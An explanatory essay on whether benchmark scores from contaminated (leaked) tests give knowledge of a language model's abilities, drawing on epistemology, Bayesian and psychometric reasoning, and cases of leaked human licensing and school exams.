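The person who looked at the stopped clock in Russell's example didn't know the time, even though a working clock would also have read twelve. Marta is in a similar position, because the model's ability would have produced a similar score on a clean test. She may still seem less lucky than the doctor, because the new infection could not yet have produced the doctor's results. The case would be harder if the model had worked out each answer as well as remembering it, because its ability would then have helped cause the score.

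Marta's belief fails Nozick's sensitivity condition, since she would have held it even if the model had lacked the ability. It passes the more lenient original safety condition if she is testing a leading model. Such models have been able to solve these problems for years, so her belief could hardly have been false, however bad the test. The repaired condition also covers other beliefs she could have formed by the same method. Her belief fails this condition because the same test could easily have led her to believe that a small model had the ability when it had only memorized the test.

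Some philosophers would add that a person knows something only if no undiscovered fact would undermine the belief. The leak is such a fact, so this condition explains why Marta doesn't know. Zagzebski objects that for any false belief, some fact would undermine it, so the strict form of the condition already requires truth. Looser forms don't rule out that Dr. Jones knows, since she has no accessible evidence against her diagnosis. They also might not rule out that an evaluator knows after searching for a leak with every available tool and finding nothing.

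### Reasons to suspect a leak

Suppose that, before Marta buys the model, a colleague sends her an audit showing that the model wrote out most of the test from memory. The audit removes her reason for thinking the score shows that the model can solve word problems, though it isn't evidence that the model can't. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. If she still believes the model can solve word problems because of its score, her belief is true but no longer justified. It therefore fails the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, and we don't need Gettier's objection to that analysis to explain why she lacks knowledge.

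A mistaken audit would have the same effect. If Marta had good reason to believe a report that the test had leaked, she could no longer use the score to justify her belief, even if the test were clean. She could regain that justification by finding evidence against the report or by using a different test, as Scale AI did when it wrote GSM1k.

The case is less clear if the audit is easy to find and Marta never looks. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence that someone ought to have can defeat a justification in the same way as evidence they do have. Much depends on how much checking we can expect of her. A school buyer may reasonably trust a published score, but a professional evaluator who never checked would have a weaker excuse, because professional evaluators know that public benchmarks often leak.

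### When "the test was clean" is a harmless mistake

Now suppose that only ten of the 1,000 problems leaked. Marta still wrongly assumes that the test was clean, but she has clearly learned something from it.

Ted Warfield described a similar case in 2005, which Bernecker (2022) retells in *Knowledge from Falsehood and Truth-Closeness*. Ted counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. One person changed seats during the count, so there are only 52. Ted's premise is false, but he seems to know that he has enough handouts. Peter Klein describes a man who remembers his secretary telling him on Friday about an appointment on Monday. She told him on Thursday, but he still knows about the appointment. Warfield and Klein conclude that people can gain knowledge from a false premise. Their critics think the knowledge comes from a true belief close to the false one.

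Montminy (2014), in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, offers a way to tell whether a false premise is harmless. A man's watch reads 2:58, and he infers that he isn't late for a meeting at seven. It is actually 2:56. Suppose he learned only that it was not exactly 2:58. If he has reason to think his watch is never far wrong, he can still conclude that he isn't late. If he has no idea how far off the watch might be, learning this leaves him no grounds for his conclusion. Montminy holds that in this second case the man never knew he wasn't late.

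Klein is more generous. According to *Epistemically Useful Falsehoods*, he holds that a conclusion is justified if the reasoning behind it is close enough to a line of reasoning that contains only truths.

By Montminy's standard, we should imagine telling Marta that her test was not clean, and nothing more. Her conclusion survives if she has good reason to think that any leak was small enough. If x of n answers were correct and m items leaked, then even if the model got every leaked item right, its accuracy on the others must be at least

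(x − m) / (n − m)

For her 910 correct answers out of 1,000, this gives the following results.

| Items leaked | Lowest possible accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 90.0% |
| 300 | 87.1% |
| 550 | 80.0% |
| 800 | 55.0% |
| 900 | 10.0% |

Marta needs only 80%, so her conclusion could still hold with over half the test thrown out, as long as the remaining items were equally hard and the leak didn't help with them. Her mistaken belief that the test was clean is therefore harmless for a wide range of leak sizes. But she has to know that the leak falls within that range, and the available detectors often miss reworded and translated items.

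This kind of knowledge is central to Hofmann and Kohl's *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge* (2025). They think Ted doesn't need the false premise that there are 53 people, because he can reason from two things he knows, that his count came to 53 and that his counts are rarely off by more than about five. If he didn't know the second, he wouldn't know that he had enough handouts either.

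An evaluator could reason the same way from the score and a limit on its error. Unlike miscounting, a leak nearly always raises the score, so the limit has to be on how much the score is inflated. The experiments with planted leaks suggest a rough limit for multiple-choice tests, but not for tests with long written answers, where a leak can account for almost the whole score.

Bernecker argues that a false premise can prevent knowledge even when it is close to the truth. In a standard Gettier case, Smith believes that his colleague Nogot owns a Ford and infers that someone in the office does. Nogot has no Ford, but another colleague, Havit, does. Bernecker adds that a relative has just left Nogot a Ford and the transfer will take a few more hours. Smith's premise is now very nearly true, yet he is still right only because of Havit. Similarly, if a power cut stopped a developer's filter just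 before it removed Marta's test from the training data, the test was very nearly clean, but her score would be no better as evidence.

It is also not enough that some true premise would have supported Marta's conclusion. In the original case, where the whole test leaked, it is true that either the test was clean or the model can solve the problems anyway. But Montminy replies to a similar example that such a truth helps only someone who knows it, and Marta's only grounds for believing this one are her false belief that the test was clean.

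### How far a leak weakens the evidence

Probabilities show how much a leak matters without settling what counts as knowledge. Let A be the proposition that the model has the ability and H the event of a high score. Bayes's theorem gives

P(A | H) = P(H | A) P(A) / [P(H | A) P(A) + P(H | not A) P(not A)]

Suppose Marta begins with even odds that a model has the ability. On a clean test, a model with the ability gets a high score with probability 0.9 and one without it with probability 0.05. A high score should then raise her belief to 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.95. If the test has leaked, the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.8, and her belief should rise only to 0.95 / 1.75, or about 0.54. The high score is now only weak evidence of ability, because a model that memorized the key would probably get one too.

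An evaluator usually doesn't know whether the test leaked. If a leak is equally likely for models with and without the ability, the same figures give these results.

| Probability that the test leaked | Belief in the ability after a high score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 25% | 79% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 100% | 54% |

The high score is some evidence of a leak. If Marta thought a leak was 50% likely before the test, she should think it about 65% likely afterward. But even if she knew the test had leaked, a low score would lower her estimate of the chance that the model has the ability from 50% to 20%, because a model that fails with the answers available probably can't do the work.

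These results depend on how confident the evaluator was before the test. If the model comes from a leading developer and she was already 95% sure that it could solve word problems, a high score on the leaked test raises her confidence only to about 96%. That confidence may be reasonable, but almost none of it comes from the test.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo holds that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. In the example, a model without the ability fails the clean test 95% of the time and the leaked one only 20% of the time, so only the clean test is severe, whatever Marta believed beforehand. Someone may therefore be 96% sure of a claim that has never been severely tested.

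Holding out a test set, the usual safeguard in machine learning, serves a similar purpose. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that developers use one part of their data, the training set, to choose a model and another, the test set, to estimate its accuracy. If the test set never influences the choice, the score will probably be close to the model's accuracy on new data of the same kind. For 910 correct answers out of 1,000, the usual 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way. That calculation no longer applies once the model has trained on the test items or its developer has used test scores to choose between versions, and publishing the margin anyway can make a badly inflated score look precise.

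Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, build the evaluator's limits into the claim about the model. They say that an evaluator e can distinguish a model g from a real capability μ, to within ε, if

|Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]| > ε

Suppose Marta accepts any model with a high score, and the capable model in the example stands in for μ. Her chances of accepting a capable and an incapable model differ by 0.85 with the clean test and by only 0.15 with the leaked one. Murty and colleagues conclude that a claim of ability means little without a description of the evaluator who accepted it. They also note that a model that learns shortcuts to the right labels can fool any evaluator who relies on a fixed set of questions.

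### Whether a clean score measures the ability

A test with no leaked answers can still be a severe test of the wrong claim. Construct validity is how well a score supports conclusions about what the test is supposed to measure. GSM8K is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and its score is the share of final answers that match the key. A leak damages construct validity because it gives the score a second possible cause, but other flaws also damage it.

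In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review also found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused some data from earlier ones, which makes it more likely that models have trained on the items.

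Reusing an exam as a benchmark can mislead an evaluator even without a leak. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME, the American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score would not show that a model could handle larger numbers.

Another check is to compare benchmarks with one another. Tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same order, and they should agree less with tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of one capability, such as reasoning, often agreed as closely with tests of other capabilities as with each other. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. This is partly a problem of labeling, since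 two benchmarks labeled "reasoning" can measure different things and both be valid.

Given the BBQ result, a Gettier case can arise without contamination. Suppose an evaluator concludes from a high BBQ score that a model is free of social bias. The model earned the score by reasoning well about the questions, and it is also free of bias for unrelated reasons. The evaluator is right, but checking the training data for BBQ's items would not have revealed that the score didn't support the conclusion.

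### Whether users must know that a model's answers are right

Marta wants to find out how capable the model is so that pupils can rely on its answers. Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that a model deserves such trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

1. To trust a model is to treat its output as enough reason for a belief.
2. It is appropriate to believe something only if one knows it.
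3. So a model is trustworthy only if its users can know from its outputs that those outputs are correct.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model's outputs are connected to the facts. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that labels every patient disease-free is right 98% of the time, but its outputs have no connection with any patient's health. Vandenburgh's main example is a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. It did very well in testing, partly because the images of sick and healthy patients came from different collections, which differed in details such as the space above the shoulders. Even if the model were usually right in a hospital, a correct diagnosis might depend on how the patient had stood for the X-ray.

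A leaked answer is like that space above the shoulders, because it lets a model succeed on the test for a reason that won't carry over to new cases. But Marta's model can solve new problems. When a pupil gives it one and it works out the correct answer, that answer could not easily have been wrong. So the model may meet Vandenburgh's standard for trust on grade-school problems, even though Marta's only reason for trusting it was a worthless score.

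Vandenburgh also describes how the surroundings can spoil a good method. A Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid may work well where SARS is rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS. An evaluator with a clean test can be in a similar position. If most of the benchmarks Marta might have chosen had leaked, and she picked one of the few that hadn't, she would resemble the driver who looks at the only real barn among fakes. Those who think the driver knows it is a barn will say that Marta knows about the model too.

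The second step of the argument is the easiest to dispute. A school could reasonably use a model that is right 95% of the time if teachers check its work, even though a pupil might not know that any given answer was right. Vandenburgh's requirement fits better where people act on an answer without checking it. The main alternative is computational reliabilism, which Grote and colleagues describe as the view that users may trust a model with a history of correct outputs, backed by safeguards such as tests under varied conditions and expert judgment. Benchmark performance is one of those safeguards, so a leaked test is a problem on this view too.

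### Private tests, fresh items and public keys

Marta's simplest remedy is to test the model again on problems it cannot have seen. In the probability example, a high score on a clean second test would raise her belief from 54% to just over 95%, almost exactly where a clean test alone would have put it. She would then know about the model's ability from the second test.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early example of what fresh test items can reveal. GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and none of ten recent ones. The comparison is rough because the recent problems may have been harder. Writing new items of equal difficulty takes a lot of work, and the items don't stay fresh. To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send every question to the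 company that runs it, which can store the questions and train on them.

Keeping a test private slows contamination but makes its scores harder to trust. Outsiders can't check whether the questions suit the test's purpose or whether the answer keys are right, so they have to take the word of the organization running the test. That organization may have an interest in the result, since it may also sell services to the companies it ranks. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and keys secret while publishing what the test measures, how its builders score it and what evidence supports it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does something close to this for face recognition, keeping the images hidden and publishing detailed reports.

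Even a private test wears out. In a mathematical model from Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, an evaluator tests each new model on k tasks drawn at random from a hidden set. A developer who can't predict the tasks does best by training its model broadly, but it learns more about the evaluator's choices each time. After t rounds, the upper limit on the resulting loss to society is proportional to

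kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and ten in each round, the limit reaches 9% of its maximum after ten rounds and 50% after a hundred. Using fewer tasks per round slows the rise but makes the scores noisier. This is a worst case in a simplified game, and the loss comes from narrow training, which can happen without any leaked items. The proposed solution is to keep adding new kinds of task, since fresh questions of the old kinds would not be enough.

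Public answer keys leak, but anyone can check them, which is how outside researchers found so many wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. If a private key contained that many errors, an evaluator would underestimate the best models and nobody outside could tell. With capped benchmarks such as CapBencher's, builders can publish a key and still detect its use, though the scores are less precise. Builders could also keep a test private while they use it and publish the items and keys when they retire it. Outsiders could then check the old results, and the leak would do little harm.

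Marta doesn't need a benchmark of that size. If she writes 100 new word problems of the kind her pupils get, and the model solves 91, the usual 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 84% to 95%, which is above the 80% she requires.

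## Leaked exams and memorized question banks in human testing

Testing organizations had to deal with leaked questions long before language models existed. They use the term "item preknowledge" when an examinee has seen a question before the exam. The term covers both candidates who buy the questions and those who come across them by accident in a practice book. How much preknowledge matters varies greatly between exams, and for one well-known test it doesn't matter at all.

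### A test that publishes its answers

Immigrants who apply for US citizenship take an oral civics test. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs the test, publishes all the questions with their answers. According to USCIS's *2025 Civics Test 128 Questions and Answers* (2025), an officer asks up to 20 of the 128 questions, and an applicant needs 12 correct answers to pass. Anyone who applied on or after October 20, 2025 takes this version. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS implements updated naturalization civics test* (2025) reports that the 2008 version had 100 questions, of which officers asked ten and applicants had to answer six correctly. Officers now stop once the result is certain, after 12 right answers or nine wrong ones.

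Nobody accuses applicants of cheating for memorizing the list. USCIS says the test assesses their knowledge of civics, and that seems fair. Someone who learns from a list that the Senate has 100 members knows it by testimony, just as someone who learned it at school does. In this report's terms, all 128 questions are target items.

The officer's 20 questions are a sample of the published list, not of American history as a whole. If the officer chooses at random, an applicant who has learned 96 of the 128 answers will pass about 97% of the time, and one who has learned 64 will pass about 23% of the time. These odds hold even though the whole list is public, but they wouldn't if the applicant knew which 20 questions to expect, because learning only 12 answers would then be enough to pass.

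USCIS accepts that some questions have correct answers not on its list, but it encourages applicants to give the listed ones, so they have some reason to memorize the list. When a question asks who holds an office, however, applicants must name the person in office on the day of the interview. A name memorized from an old list can therefore be wrong after an election, just as a model's memorized answer can.

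A pass is good evidence that an applicant has learned much of the list, but weak evidence that they understand how the government works, because they may have learned nothing else. Drawing that broader conclusion would mean treating the 128 questions as a sample of the subject, in which case publishing them would be a mistake.

### Medical licensing scores from Nepal

Medicine is too large a subject to cover with a list of 128 questions. Exams for doctors therefore test only a sample of it, and the organizations that write the questions try to keep them secret.

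The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) is a series of exams that licensing authorities across the country use to decide who may practice medicine. On January 31, USMLE (2024) announced that it had found "a pattern of anomalous exam performance associated with Nepal". It said highly irregular patterns can indicate that people had unauthorized access to exam content beforehand. It invalidated the scores of a group of examinees and required them to take new exams to validate their results.

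In an FAQ that June, USMLE stated that every examinee it had flagged had irregularities it would expect in fewer than one in 100 million cases under normal testing conditions. If that figure is right, the chance that even one of a million ordinary examinees would produce such results is about 1%. But the figure depends on assumptions about how ordinary examinees behave. People who studied at the same schools from the same legitimate materials may resemble one another more than a calculation allows for. USMLE referred to "rigorous forensic analyses" but did not explain there what the irregularities were, so outsiders can't judge how well it accounted for such resemblances.

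Even conclusive evidence of a leak would not show that these doctors were ignorant of medicine, and USMLE did not claim that they were. The policies USMLE adopted for the group concern whether a passing result is "a valid measure of an Examinee's competence". Under these policies, a question about a score doesn't necessarily mean the examinee did anything irregular, or did so knowingly. USMLE handles accusations of misconduct separately.

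Examinees could argue that their score was valid or retake the exam for free. If they passed the retake, the new result would go on their record, but the old one would stay marked "Score Not Available". The policies also withheld results on Step 3, the last exam in the series, until an examinee had valid passes in Step 1 and in Step 2's test of clinical knowledge, even if nobody had questioned the Step 3 result.

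An examinee who failed the new exam, or who did not respond within 15 days, faced a three-year suspension, and a second failure after that meant a permanent ban. USMLE could not tell from a suspicious score whether an examinee was competent, but it required the examinee to prove it.

Two Nepali doctors, Latika Giri and Swechha Shrestha, sued the National Board of Medical Examiners, one of the organizations behind the exam, arguing that it had thrown out scores because of examinees' ethnicity and national origin. Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025) reports that a federal judge, Christopher Cooper, dismissed the case on January 27, 2025. He found that the doctors had given up their claims by signing release forms, and that in any event they had not stated a valid claim of discrimination. Neither reason depends on whether the scores were valid,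 so the dismissal leaves open whether the statistical analysis was sound.

### A review course and radiologists' recalls

In *ABIM Sanctions Physicians for Ethical Violations* (2010), the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists, announced penalties for 139 doctors who had taken a course called Arora Board Review. The course encouraged doctors to send in questions from memory right after their exam, and it gave them questions that earlier examinees had supplied. ABIM removed hundreds of questions from its pool.

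ABIM's evidence concerned the doctors' conduct, and its announcement gave no score statistics. *Doctors Caught Cheating on ABIM Certification Exam* (Jones, 2010) quotes a description of "reams of emails" between the doctor who ran the course and the people who took it. ABIM also sued five doctors for copyright infringement, misappropriation of trade secrets and breach of contract, according to American Medical News (2010). A week later, ABIM announced a settlement that permanently barred the course's owner from collecting or selling ABIM's questions.

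ABIM did not have to show that the 139 doctors lacked knowledge. Its president, Christine Cassel, said that certification assures patients that their doctors are competent and knowledgeable, but ABIM accused the doctors of breaking their word. Everyone who takes the exam signs a pledge not to disclose its content. ABIM suspended certifications for up to five years based on how serious the offense was, not on how much the leaked questions might have helped. It also punished doctors for disclosing questions from exams they had already taken, which could not have raised their scores on those exams.

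In January 2012 CNN reported that trainee radiologists were memorizing exam questions and writing them down afterward for later trainees, in notes they called "recalls". Radiologists disagreed about whether this was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *CNN investigation targets radiology board exam cheating* reports that CNN obtained at least 15 years' worth of questions and answers, some as slide presentations. The evidence consisted of these files and what trainees told reporters, with no analysis of scores.

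Recalls were useful because the American Board of Radiology reused its questions. Health Imaging's *ABR cracks down on exam recalls* reports that half of each year's questions came from earlier exams. A resident who could answer 60% of the questions without recalls, and who had memorized every reused one, would score 100% on the old half and 60% on the new half, or 80% overall.

Army residents in San Antonio had used recalls, which the Army defended as "one of several tools to improve medical knowledge and prepare for the exam" in a statement quoted in Radiology Business' *Army Medical Students Cheated on Rad Board Exam, CNN Reports*. Gary Becker, the board's executive director, called the practice cheating. According to AuntMinnie's *Controversy erupts over CNN article on board 'recalls'*, some radiologists agreed with him, others considered recalls a normal part of training, and many thought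 the board had ignored the practice for years.

The board did not say that radiologists who had used recalls were incompetent. Becker, in *American Board of Radiology Response to CNN story on Test Recalls*, wrote that the board had many other checks on doctors' knowledge and skills besides these tests. If so, patients had some reason to trust a radiologist even if the exam score meant little. The board also planned a new computer-based exam, which would make old recalls less useful.

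Sharing remembered exam questions is still a problem. Free Press Journal's *NEET PG 2026* (2026) reports that India's medical examinations board warned candidates, teachers and coaching institutes not to circulate any from its August 30 exam.

### Comparing exposed and secure items

Many testing programs reuse questions because new ones are expensive to write. Wang (2016), a doctoral dissertation, mentions the GRE, an exam for graduate admissions, and the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Reuse creates a risk of leaks, but it also helps programs detect them, because some questions will have appeared many times and others hardly ever. Someone who saw leaked questions before the exam should do suspiciously well on the frequently used ones compared with the rest.

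The procedure starts by dividing the exam into exposed items, which may have leaked, and secure items, which almost nobody can have seen. The program then estimates each examinee's ability twice, once from each group, with a method that allows for differences in difficulty. If the estimates are θ<sub>E</sub> for the exposed items and θ<sub>S</sub> for the secure ones, a standardized difference is

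z = (θ<sub>E</sub> − θ<sub>S</sub>) / √(SE<sub>E</sub>² + SE<sub>S</sub>²)

where each SE is the standard error of an estimate, a measure of how far it is likely to be off. The program flags examinees with unusually large values for further review. Wang's approach is to check the exposed items against what an examinee's performance on the secure ones would predict.

Suppose an exam has 100 exposed and 100 secure items of equal difficulty, and a candidate gets 85 of the exposed items right but only 60 of the secure ones. If we use those two percentages to estimate the standard error, the difference is about 4.1 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large in about one in 50,000 honest candidates. That is strong evidence against a candidate the program already suspected, but a program that tests 50,000 people should expect to flag about one wrongly.

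This method detects weak candidates much more easily than strong ones. Someone who gets 95 of 100 secure items right can gain at most five on 100 exposed ones, and a gap of five is too common to justify an accusation. This matters less to a board that wants to keep incompetent doctors out, because the candidates who escape detection are mostly those who would have passed anyway.

Comparing scores on exposed and secure items can also understate preknowledge if the secure items have leaked, because the gap then shrinks. It can overstate preknowledge if the exposed items cover topics that teachers have legitimately come to emphasize. Programs therefore look for other signs, such as unusually fast correct answers. One method compares each response time with those of people who had no preknowledge, and treats right and wrong answers separately.

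Comparing a model's results on leaked and fresh items relies on the same idea and has the same weaknesses. Response times are less helpful with models than with people, because a model that answers the robe problem with only "3" takes about as long whether it remembered the number or calculated it. If the model writes out its reasoning, the length of that reasoning might give some indication.

The score on the secure items is more useful to the licensing board than the gap. The candidate in the example can answer about 60% of questions they haven't seen. The board can use that figure to decide whether to license them, without finding out how they got the other answers.

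### Giving a school district its old test

Test scores can rise without a matching rise in ability even when nobody has seen the questions. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district used a commercial multiple-choice exam that the researchers call Test C until 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. The district published each school's results, and schools were under pressure to do well.

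In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's mathematics score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national average for the seventh month of third grade, when the district gave its tests, and each tenth of a point represents one month of school.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Test C in 1986, its last year of use | 4.25 |
| Test B in 1987, its first year of use | 3.7 |
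| Test B in 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C in 1990, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

The schools seemed to have recovered completely from the change of test when judged by Test B, but on Test C they had lost about four months since 1986. The publisher had compared Test C with an older national sample than the one it used for Test B, which made Test C scores look higher. After correcting for this, Koretz and colleagues put the 1990 result on Test C at 3.7, six months below the result on Test B.

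That corrected figure is the same as the first-year score on Test B, when teachers had had little time to adapt to it. The match may be partly a coincidence because the two tests use different scales, but it suggests that pupils' knowledge of mathematics changed little between 1987 and 1990, while their official scores rose by about six months. The 1986 score may also have been inflated, since teachers knew Test C well by then.

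Comparing the same pupils on both tests gave a similar result. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and at the 51st on Test C, a gap of seven months in grade equivalents. The gap was 13 percentile points in vocabulary but only four in reading, where the grade equivalents were the same. Koretz and colleagues had expected a larger effect in mathematics, because earlier research had found more score inflation there.

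Pupils might have done worse on Test C simply because it didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same type, a few weeks after the official test. This form didn't count either, but the median pupil in mathematics scored at the 78th percentile both times. The result also suggests that pupils had not just memorized the official questions, since that would not have helped on the parallel form. Koretz and colleagues warn that practice on the official test could have hidden a drop from either cause. Changes in the district's population probably don't explain the lower Test C scores, because the share of minority pupils in the schools hardly changed on average.

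The researchers also wrote their own test, which covered the same content as Test B in a different format and included some open-ended questions. They used two other districts to adjust for the harder question types. After this adjustment, pupils in the district still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics on the new test than on Test B. Teachers appear to have prepared pupils for the kinds of question on Test B, at the expense of mathematics more broadly.

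*Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that supporters of this explanation rely on very little evidence, including one study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests. The complaint is fair because nobody can repeat the study or check whether Test C suited what the schools were teaching in 1990. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because the results were politically risky, and that risk led one of their main sites to withdraw weeks before the testing. They also call their findings, which cover one grade in one district, preliminary.

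If their explanation is right, GSM1k can reveal that a language model has memorized GSM8K's items, but not that a developer has trained the model heavily on problems of exactly that type. Scale AI wrote GSM1k to resemble GSM8K as closely as possible, which makes it much like the parallel form of Test B, so such training would help equally with both tests. The versions of GSM8K with an irrelevant detail are more like Test C, since they require the same mathematics in a form the model is less prepared for. Leading models of the time showed almost no drop on GSM1k but a large one on those versions.

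### Intent and memory

People usually cheat deliberately. The doctors ABIM punished had signed a pledge and knew what they were sending. A model has made no promise and doesn't choose its training data, so if anyone is to blame for a leak, it is the developer, who is more like the owner of the review course.

Whether an examinee is to blame makes little difference to what a score shows, however. USMLE can invalidate a score without deciding whether the examinee knew of a leak. A candidate might buy an ordinary practice book without realizing that some of its questions are still in use. That candidate has done nothing wrong and may now know the answers, but the score is no better as evidence than a cheater's. Much the same is true of a model whose training data happened to contain a few benchmark items.

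When an exam leaks, investigators can look for evidence of intent, because the people involved write emails and can confess. Those people also usually know which questions they saw in advance. Investigators generally can't learn from a model which of its answers came from a leak, so they have to search its training data or test it on altered questions.

The more important difference is how much a model can memorize. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had memorized over a thousand GSM8K problems with their answers. Hardly any pupil would try this, because learning to halve and add is far easier than memorizing a thousand answers. A pupil's high score on that test would therefore be some evidence that the pupil could do arithmetic, even if the answers were known to have leaked. The same score from a model would be weaker evidence, because a model can memorize the answers so easily.

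With doctors, the evidence is probably somewhere in between. Someone who understood none of the terms would find it very hard to memorize hundreds of clinical questions. A doctor who manages it most likely knows a good deal of medicine already, though perhaps not enough to pass without doing so.

Leaks of human exams are also less exact than leaks of benchmarks. Examinees leave with only what they remember of the questions and without the answer key, so later candidates rely on answers that earlier ones worked out and may have got wrong. A leaked benchmark file usually contains every question word for word, along with the official answer.

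### Retesting people and models

A new exam shows whether a person is competent now, but it doesn't show whether they earned their first score, because they may have studied in the months between. USMLE's policy of permanently keeping the first result off the record therefore makes sense even when a doctor passes the second time.

A retest can show more about a model than about a person. If the developer hasn't changed the model, it has learned nothing since the first test, so its result on a fresh test a year later also applies to that earlier time. An evaluator can ask it thousands of new questions, repeat each one many times, and change a single detail to see whether the answer changes. Researchers with their own models can also train a copy without the leaked items, which is impossible with people. The main practical difficulty is that a company may update or withdraw a model before anyone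 retests it.

People also have the advantage that an exam is rarely the only evidence about them. Residents work for years under senior doctors who see their mistakes. This supervision is presumably one of the checks Becker had in mind, and it limits the harm if one score turns out to be worthless. A buyer who has only a model's benchmark results lacks such evidence, although a company that has used the model in its own work for several months may have some.

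### Whether cramming teaches the subject

The Army's defense of recalls depends on whether people learn the subject by studying leaked questions, and they can. A resident who goes through 15 years of radiology questions and looks up the reason for each answer has studied a large part of radiology, and might do well on new questions. Another resident might learn only which option to choose. Both could get full marks on the reused half of the exam, so the difference would show only in their scores on the new half.

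The school district's results show that preparing pupils for a test can raise their scores on it without teaching them much that carries over to another test. But the pupils did know some mathematics, since they scored at the 51st percentile, about the national average, on a test nobody had prepared them for. Test B exaggerated what they knew, though someone who had seen only the gap between the tests might have underestimated it.

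The same range of results occurs in models. The leaked science answers in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment also helped models on a harder test, but the values in Singh's experiment were arbitrary, so there was no method to learn from them.

What a student or a model can learn from a leak depends partly on what leaked. A list of answer letters teaches almost nothing about medicine or arithmetic, while a worked solution can teach a method to someone who can follow it. People can also stop at a step they don't understand and look it up. A model can't do this in ordinary training, so whether it learns the method depends more on what else is in its data.
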